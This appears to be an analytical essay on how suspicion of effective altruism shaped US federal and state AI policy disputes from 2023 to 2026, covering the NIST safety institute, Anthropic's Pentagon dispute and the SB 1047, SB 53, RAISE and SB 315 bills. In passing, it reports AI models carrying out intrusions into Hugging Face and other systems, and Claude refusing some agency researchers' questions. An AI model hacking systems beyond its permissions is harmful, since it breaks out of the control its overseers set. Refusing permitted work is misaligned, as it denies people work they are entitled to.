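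This was the clearest motive-based objection of the period. The critics did not accuse Christiano of bad research or identify a test he would run badly. But there was little evidence that these critics existed. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano, telling VentureBeat that he was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the executive order gave the institute. Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists, because NIST had always done well-grounded measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to whoever holds the job, and a person's philanthropic connections have little bearing on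 it.

Christiano was appointed the following month. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* described the staff opposition as rumour and VentureBeat's report as controversial.

After the appointment, opinion writers directed the wider suspicion at Christiano by name. A writer in The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, called him a leader of effective altruism and part of an "infiltration" of the government by its ideologues, and said Christiano believed there was a 50/50 chance that AI would cause human extinction. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reproduced a social media post that included an important condition: he put the chance of doom at 50 percent once AI systems were as intelligent as humans. The article presented his appointment, RAND's grants and the executive order as parts of one pattern.

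### Cruz's three letters

In 2024 Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Democrats controlled the committee, so he could ask for documents but had little power to compel anyone to produce them. He wrote three letters that year about outside influence on AI policy, and in each he blamed a different source.

In July he asked Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, which of her department's AI staff had come from outside organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he also argued that Congress had never enacted the reporting requirements in Biden's order and that they would discourage new companies. But most of his questions were about staff. He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and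 concluded that large AI companies were using such arrangements to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda".

Cruz had a good point about transparency, because agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, but his theory of the motive was less convincing. He cited Christiano's old job at OpenAI as an example of close ties to the dominant companies, and wrongly called him the head of the institute, whose director was Elizabeth Kelly. He also complained about Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had funded posts for his associates in the White House science office. The Schmidt example weakens the idea of a specifically effective altruist scheme, though it supports a general complaint about rich people paying for government staff.

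In September Cruz wrote to Matheny, asking him to explain RAND's part in the order and to list everyone who had worked on it. Much of the letter was about censorship. Cruz believed that the Biden administration wanted to control what AI systems could say, and that RAND had earlier helped it to police speech on social media. He cited effective altruism as one of RAND's links to "incumbent AI companies". He cited Tasha McCauley as another, since she worked part-time for RAND and, he noted, had "just left OpenAI's board last November".

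McCauley was a poor example of someone protecting OpenAI's interests, because she had lost her board seat over the vote to fire Altman. Cruz did not mention the vote. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of these AI companies, although Moskovitz and his wife provided most of its money.

In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reproduces much of his request. He objected that the Centre had lobbied officials, co-hosted a conference on safety plans with the British government's AI institute, and apparently helped shape NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. He thought it was mainly interested in "left-wing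 social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI.

Within five months, Cruz had attributed similar safety measures to AI companies trying to shut out competitors, an administration trying to censor its citizens, and Europeans trying to export their regulations. All three motives could exist at once, but he could have made each accusation without examining whether any particular safety test was worth doing.

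### One funder behind many voices

Open Philanthropy had published the $16 million in grants that Cruz complained about, and he cited its own web pages for them. Its page *RAND Corporation* lists a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023. It also published an earlier gift of $5.5 million, for a policy training programme and a research fund, and named the employee who had recommended it. Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted to reduce risks from advanced AI, which is also what its critics accused it of wanting, so these published grants are not evidence of a concealed aim.

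Even with the grants published, policymakers could overestimate how independent their advisers were from one another. Suppose a senator hears testimony from a RAND researcher, reads a paper from CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Helen Toner worked, and takes advice from a colleague's AI fellow, whose salary comes through the Horizon Institute. All three organisations took money from Open Philanthropy, and Matheny was CSET's founding director, RAND's chief executive and a member of Horizon's board. The senator could look this up, but few people check the funding of everyone they talk to. If the three sources agreed, it would be natural to give their agreement more weight than it deserves.

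This is the critics' best point, and it applies even if every expert is sincere, because a funder can greatly influence a debate just by paying people who already agree with it. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

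A senator who learned that the three opinions had a common funder should treat them as closer to one opinion than three. That opinion could still be right. Whether companies should report their safety tests depends on what the reports would cost and reveal, which can't be determined from funding records.

It is harder to show that a funder directed anyone. The Washington Examiner looked at Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny brought from CSET to the White House. Buchanan helped design restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. The newspaper reported that some people saw a conflict of interest in these ties. But its own documents show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, and it acknowledged that donors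 often support people who already share their views. Buchanan said he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

Critics also drew opposite conclusions about the same network's views on China. During the OpenAI crisis, a Daily Beast columnist accused effective altruists of being too lenient toward Beijing. Three months later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argued from the left that think tanks linked to the movement were pushing Washington into an arms race. People in the network may well have disagreed with each other about China. Either way, critics could not infer their aims from knowing who funded them.

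### The AI Safety Institute under Trump

In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, the AI Safety Institute faced layoffs. Fortune (2025) reported that the cuts might be fatal because the institute was new and most of its staff were still on probation. The part of NIST that ran a subsidy programme for semiconductor factories also faced layoffs, and it too was new but had nothing to do with effective altruism. The threat to the institute is therefore weak evidence that the administration was acting on suspicion of its staff's beliefs, or that people who had objected to Christiano were taking revenge.

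Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, defended the institute on its merits, saying that abolishing it would not make American AI companies more competitive. OpenAI, Google, Apple, Meta and Anthropic had all agreed to help with its work, which suggests that they did not find its standards very burdensome. A suspicious reader could take their cooperation as a sign of regulatory capture.

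The administration still supported some testing, and its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, included plans to strengthen safety tests. Anthropic welcomed those plans and said many of the document's recommendations matched its own advice, though it still wanted transparency rules and strict export controls. The company also had an interest in staying on good terms with the government, which had just become a major customer.

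### David Sacks and Anthropic

The politeness did not last. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay arguing that people should admit that AI could threaten humanity and work out how to control it. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's chief adviser on AI, answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

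People can check Sacks's complaint about the effects of regulation on start-ups, but his accusation of regulatory capture was about Anthropic's motives. He was saying that the company did not believe its own warnings, or at least that it was using them to get rules that would hold back its competitors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later, mostly on policy, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that the California law Anthropic had supported could hardly crush start-ups, because it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers. He said the company preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, because the ban offered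 no federal rules in their place. Anthropic had also given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

The exemption is a strong answer to the complaint about start-ups but a weaker one to the charge of capture, because a law requiring companies to publish safety plans costs less to obey for a company that already publishes them than for a large rival that does not. The lost Chinese revenue is better evidence of sincerity, since it is a costly signal in the sense of Toner's paper. It shows that Anthropic was serious about China, but it is weaker evidence that the company feared AI.

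Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) said both sides could be accused of hypocrisy. Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry themselves, while Anthropic was raising and spending billions to advance a technology that it said people should fear. Axios predicted that Anthropic's campaign for regulation would not win it any influence in Trump's Washington. But it also noted that Amodei had endorsed Kamala Harris for president and stayed away from White House technology events, so suspicion of his safety views was only part of the problem. At that point Anthropic had not lost its federal business over the dispute and still had a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million.

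### Distance from effective altruism

Neither Sacks in his remarks nor Amodei in his reply mentioned effective altruism. The next month Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. During 2025 Moskovitz also transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The charity, rather than Moskovitz personally, would then profit if Anthropic did well.

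There is little sign that critics saw the new name of effective altruism's largest AI funder, or the transferred shares, as concealment. The Washington Examiner was suspicious of the funder's influence, but it reported both changes without suggesting that anyone was trying to hide. Critics could have made that charge, since Gizmodo had ridiculed OpenAI in 2023 for denying that its directors were effective altruists, and the funder's new name might have attracted the same treatment.

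On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of war, wrote on X that Anthropic had "cloaked" itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to seize a veto over military operations. He also mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". His accusation that Anthropic was showing off its altruism to hide a desire for power was almost the opposite of the one made by OpenAI's critics, who had thought the directors were hiding their connection to the movement. Four months earlier, Amodei had defended Anthropic without using the term "effective altruism".

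Some effective altruists welcomed the association with Anthropic. In *Department of War*, an EA Forum thread that reproduces Hegseth's post, one participant said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another called this virtue signalling and warned that the movement now had a serious problem with about half of the American political spectrum. A third pointed out that Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons on principle, but thought the technology was not yet reliable. Even if Anthropic stopped using the label, effective altruists could still claim its victories and its enemies could still blame them for its decisions.

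### The Pentagon and the courts

Anthropic's quarrel with Hegseth began over a contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions: the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), after months of negotiations Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of defence contracts.

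Government officials objected to the content of Anthropic's terms because they feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and that this could lead to deaths. Hegseth also objected to the company's motives, attributing the terms to ideology and ambition. He had acted under two different laws, so two courts then had to consider how much those motives mattered.

In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in a case over its designation as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The law covered the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and the judge read it as requiring a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have.

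On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law covered the risk of anyone interfering with a product, with or without hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. They did not dispute the California judge's view that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

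The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's reasons. The California judge concluded that he was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The appeals court found that his order resulted from the company's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy of AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Hegseth's post supports the California judge's conclusion, since he spent much of it on Anthropic's supposed ideology. But the contract dispute came first, and the Pentagon might have dropped a supplier over it whatever officials there thought of effective altruism.

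By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The California ruling still blocked the broader designation, but the Pentagon could order its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work.

### How often critics mentioned the board crisis

Critics in these federal disputes almost never cited OpenAI's old board, though it was an obvious example for anyone arguing that effective altruists could not be trusted with power.

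| Dispute | Main objection | Board crisis mentioned? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and Biden's order, 2023–24 | Motive: Open Philanthropy's money and ties to AI companies | Once, when Cruz noted McCauley's departure | The order took effect |
| House letter to NIST, 2023 | Procedure and research quality; reportedly motive in private | No | NIST considered a competitive process |
| Christiano's appointment, 2024 | Motive: ties to effective altruism | No | He got the job |
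| Fellows and the Centre for the Governance of AI, 2024 | Mostly motive: funders and foreign ties | No | Cruz asked for records and an investigation |
| Sacks and Anthropic, 2025 | Motive, plus harm to start-ups | No | Anthropic kept its defence agreement for the time being |
| Hegseth and Anthropic, 2026 | Contract terms and motive | No | A court blocked one designation and another upheld one |

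Critics may have mentioned Altman's firing in remarks that reporters didn't quote. But its absence is striking in cases where it would have been easy to use. Toner and McCauley had both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, but Cruz did not mention them when he asked the Justice Department to investigate the centre. VentureBeat and The Federalist both reminded readers of Sam Bankman-Fried when they wrote about Christiano, but neither mentioned Altman's firing.

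Cruz's theory also shows how little the crisis had changed some people's minds. Eight months after the firing, he still treated effective altruists as agents of the big AI companies. A critic who believed effective altruism was behind the firing would more naturally have accused the movement of fanaticism, as The Federalist did.

The crisis could still have influenced people who never said so. A congressional aide, for example, might have first heard of effective altruism in November 2023 and been more suspicious of Christiano the following March because of it.

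### Federal policy in late 2026

Trump nearly signed a new executive order on AI in May 2026 but backed off. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played key roles in lobbying against it. Many of Trump's supporters, however, wanted AI regulation.

By August the administration had an executive order and a framework for evaluating powerful models, which it reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. The framework was voluntary, and the order specified that it was not a "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House refused to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) questioned how officials could enforce it and said the secrecy might not reassure the public after OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face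 and Anthropic's had carried out three similar intrusions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it secret "baffling".

Nolan (2026) reported that smaller AI companies also feared the government might be quietly choosing who would get ahead, and quoted a critic who called the arrangement "de facto licensing" behind closed doors. This resembles the old charge of regulatory capture, but it concerns how the framework works, and the White House could address it by publishing the rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight of the most powerful models under a civilian-led federal framework. She argued that people should be able to see and question the rules, which they could not do if the national security agencies kept them.

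In August, Sacks said again on the podcast he co-hosts that Amodei's strategy was regulatory capture. He also called it "hubristic" of Anthropic to imagine that it might one day be the only private company in the world. According to Fortune (2026), the claim that Anthropic imagined this came second-hand from another investor, Gavin Baker, who attributed it to people he trusted, and Amodei responded on X, where he rarely posts. That month, the White House was consulting Anthropic about how to test AI models while the Pentagon was defending in court its decision to treat the company as a security risk.

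## Did the same suspicion shape the fights over state AI laws?

Opponents of AI safety laws attacked effective altruists most openly in California in the summer of 2024. As the legislature came close to passing SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, critics published articles about who had helped write it, who paid them and what one of them stood to earn. The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated reasons did not concern its backers. Over the next two years, California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on the same subject, while new arguments about money focused on Elon Musk, Anthropic and a congressional primary in Manhattan.

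### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. It applied to a new model only if training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model that existed in June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

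In the version that the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to meet many of its duties before they began training a model. A developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a redacted safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue, and it could not punish employees who reported violations.

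The bill defined critical harm narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms counted only if they were comparably grave. Harm from information a model provided did not count if an ordinary person could find that information elsewhere.

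SB 1047 was a moderate safety proposal, but it went further than Biden's executive order because under it a company could break the law by releasing a model.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. In California, sponsors formally back a bill and help draft it. Critics focused on the Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had published the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by Altman. The Center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to the bill.

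The critics said the Center had written SB 1047 "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast that Wiener had already announced he wanted a bill on AI risk when he asked the sponsors to help flesh it out, and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. By both accounts, the Center had a good deal of influence over the text.

### Objections to the bill's contents

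Most of the opposition to SB 1047 concerned what the bill would do. Google, Meta and OpenAI predicted that it would hamper innovation by regulating how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, such as the spread of biological weapons.

Other critics objected to how the bill would be enforced. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quoted Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up and objected to a "small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". He also disliked that the version then before the legislature required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. That requirement is the most likely origin of a rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. Some venture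 capital firms spread the rumour, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

The most technically substantive objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and retrain. SB 1047 held the original developer responsible for an altered copy of its model unless someone had retrained the copy with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for the bill to apply. The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe after that much retraining. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, perhaps 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure.

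The final bill kept this threshold and added a second, a cost of more than $10 million. A company that gave its model away would therefore have had to take reasonable care over changes it could neither see nor stop. Supporters could point out that the shutdown rule covered only copies under the developer's control, so nobody would have to build a kill switch into a model that others had downloaded. Wiener said in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred after a developer had failed to test a model or reduce its risks. These limits should have reassured most start-ups, but a large company deciding whether to release an open model would still have had reason to worry.

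People could make these objections without distrusting the sponsors. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, told Goldman he agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable, but he thought it overlooked public bodies, charities and groups of researchers that might also train large models. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the Californian Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill, did not oppose safety work in general. Lofgren had backed extra money for the federal AI Safety Institute.

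The Markup (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters criticizing SB 1047 but said little about its whistleblower protections. The companies may have had no objection to those protections, or they may not have wanted to object publicly.

### Objections to the bill's backers

Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator, responded on social media to a list of effective altruist groups that supported the bill by writing, "EA just doing EA things." His objection was to the groups' motives, and it would have applied to any bill they supported.

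Pirate Wires made a more specific charge in July 2024. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director and a prominent advocate of SB 1047, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that launched publicly that week and whose first products included AI safety tools. Pirate Wires argued that if the bill forced developers to hire auditors and document their tests, Hendrycks could make money from a market he had helped to create.

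Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble an accountant's, checking whether a company had done what it said it would, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that such an auditor would still need test data, which Gray Swan's tools could supply. In a statement on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become an auditing business. To avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

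Pirate Wires had asked a fair question, because someone who owns part of a testing company is a poor judge of how much testing the law should require. Legislators were entitled to know about the stake. Hendrycks's answer dealt with the financial conflict but could not settle whether annual audits were a good idea.

The following month Dean W. Ball combined both kinds of objection in a second Pirate Wires article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He argued that under the bill developers would be liable for crimes committed by strangers and open models would gradually die out. He also argued that housing policy partly explained why Wiener would not give way. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more house-building. Of this, $500,000 had gone to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's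 housing bills.

The housing connection is weak evidence. Wiener and Open Philanthropy both wanted more homes, a cause he had championed since at least 2018, but wanting more homes doesn't obviously lead to believing that AI is dangerous. Ball had a better argument, which was about who had advised the legislature. He said groups worried about extinction were almost the only ones working on AI policy when ChatGPT appeared, so politicians relied on them. The US Senate later heard from more than 150 people with different views and became less keen on strict rules for models. The California legislature had no comparable process. If Ball is right, legislators needed to invite more people, whether or not the first advisers were sincere.

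Some opponents also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried. After the veto, From the New World, a newsletter whose author ran a group opposed to the bill, listed him with Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as donors linked to the Center for AI Safety. A link to Bankman-Fried was damaging regardless of how much he had given.

Supporters discussed motives too. Hendrycks said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former AI company employees, who wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. These claims are plausible, but they do not resolve the problem of open models, just as Tan's remark does not rebut the case for audits.

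OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed SB 1047, which fits badly with the accusation that the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies, meant to protect them from competition. Many opponents made that accusation, according to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill. Anthropic had reservations about an earlier version but came round after Wiener made changes, and Musk's company xAI was in favour.

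Neither Pirate Wires article mentions Altman's firing, but Alexander mentioned it in passing while listing celebrities who supported SB 1047. One of them, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, is married to Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove Altman. An opponent looking for effective altruist connections could have emphasized that marriage.

The employees' letter came closer to drawing a lesson from OpenAI's troubles. The signers wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the companies' incentives. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known structure of that kind, and it had lost a fight with investors and staff seven months earlier. On this reading, the crisis was a reason to pass a law.

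### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data, and would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

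Newsom did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or the sponsors in his veto message. That is limited evidence of what he thought in private, since a governor gains little by insulting a bill's supporters while vetoing it. But he also wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he cited the federal AI Safety Institute as a source of sound, evidence-based guidance. Critics in Washington had warned for months that effective altruists had infiltrated the institute. Newsom evidently did not share their alarm, or did not think it worth mentioning.

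In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener protested that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He noted that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The three sponsors called the veto a setback and promised to keep working on AI safety legislation.

### SB 53

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The Hill described SB 53 as much better received than SB 1047, which would have required safety testing before release and held developers accountable for harm.

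Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). OpenAI did not endorse it.

Newsom's main reason for rejecting SB 1047 does not explain why he signed SB 53. The new law also applies only to large developers, so it offers no more protection against a small, specialised and dangerous model than the old bill did. He probably signed it because it places less of a burden on companies. Publishing a safety protocol, as SB 53 requires, carries far less legal risk than being barred from releasing a model until the developer has judged the danger reasonable, as SB 1047 proposed.

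The comparison also suggests that the backers' identity was not the main obstacle. Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) was a main supporter of both, but the one that became law had lost the parts that critics had attacked for their content. If effective altruist connections had been the main reason SB 1047 failed, a gentler text should not have helped much. The comparison isn't a clean test, because Anthropic's support was firmer in 2025 and another year of AI development may have changed minds.

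### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI was in court against Musk, and its lawyers demanded documents from groups that had criticised the company. One target was Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A sheriff's deputy came to his door during dinner with a subpoena for, among other things, all his private communications about the bill. Calvin did not speak publicly about the subpoena until Newsom had signed the bill, to avoid distracting from it. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his account.

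OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics. Jason Kwon, by then its chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff was standard procedure. According to The Decoder, he also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, received a similar demand at home in Oklahoma. He wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk was funding him, he would have answered with "a simple 'man I wish'". Helen Toner joined the criticism. Fortune (2025) quoted her as saying that some of what OpenAI did was great but that "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work are really not".

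OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask Encode about Musk. Encode had criticised the restructuring that Musk was trying to stop in court, and secret coordination between them could have been relevant to the lawsuit. But OpenAI did not need every message about a state transparency bill to ask about Musk's money. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that in August the court said it was reconsidering its permission for some of these inquiries after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain.

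Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, at least for a time, but said the episode had left his organisation "uninsurable". Every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Suspicion about funding did not stop SB 53, but it created serious problems for a small organisation that denied having that funding.

Johnston went on criticising OpenAI, now with the new law to cite. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety plan. OpenAI replied that tests and its internal experts supported its judgement about the model. Fortune (2026) reported Calvin's answer that he had read the documents and saw no ambiguity in them. The accusation may be wrong, but anyone can check it by comparing the published plan with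 what OpenAI did, without knowing who pays Johnston.

### The RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Its chief sponsor was Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman and former software engineer. The act requires large developers to have a safety plan, follow it and disclose serious incidents. An earlier version also required outside audits, but legislators dropped that provision after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Springfield Business Journal reported that New York had kept a single audit, required when a company first became large enough to be covered, but this is inconsistent with lawyers' later summaries of the law.

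By then Bores was running for Congress, and a powerful super PAC called Leading the Future opposed him. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. Leading the Future's backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted a single national approach to AI regulation. Its spokesman said it would protect consumers "without ceding America’s technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

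The phrase recalls the language that critics of effective altruism had used since 2023, but the committee planned to avoid AI in its advertisements and focus on subjects such as jobs and immigration. Its advertisements against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies US immigration enforcement, and for taking donations from the company's employees. They also attacked the support he received from rival AI committees.

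According to News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*, Bores said he had left Palantir in 2019 because of its immigration work, and his campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter claiming that the advertisements were defamatory. One of Palantir's founders was helping to pay for the advertisements. In *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, Bores wrote that their real purpose was to frighten other politicians away from regulating AI.

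Committees favouring AI safety spent well over twice as much supporting Bores as the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. One of those committees, Public First Action, eventually raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, as Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported. Bores could fairly complain about billionaires, but a voter who wanted AI companies to stay out of elections could fairly object to both camps.

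Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 by about 39 percent to 35. The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Some people thought the attacks had mainly made Bores better known. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the defeat was unlikely to scare other candidates away from AI safety. Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies were getting very little for their millions across 35 elections, but a campaign finance specialist quoted by Scripps News said the spending was "absolutely working".

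In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies interested in the seat, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Whatever voters thought of the advertisements, he had decided that distrusting both sides' money was good politics.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Two weeks after Bores's defeat, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. It has the same basic design as the California and New York laws but adds the annual independent audits that New York had dropped. Audits begin in 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

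OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and drew only five votes against it in the Senate. TechNet, a technology industry group that had also opposed SB 1047, made a reasonable objection to the bill's content. It said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or clear guidance, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

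| Measure | Main requirements | Position of leading AI companies | Motive-based objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Testing, shutdown capability, audits; no release at unreasonable risk | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; xAI and, cautiously, Anthropic for | Many, about effective altruist funding and Hendrycks's company |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Anthropic for; OpenAI did not endorse it | OpenAI's questions about Musk; Sacks's charge against Anthropic |
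| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports | Heavy industry lobbying over the text | Mostly in the later campaign against Bores |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Similar to SB 53, plus annual audits | OpenAI and Anthropic for | None prominent |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | Rules for independent AI assessments and a register of auditors | Not prominent in coverage | None prominent |

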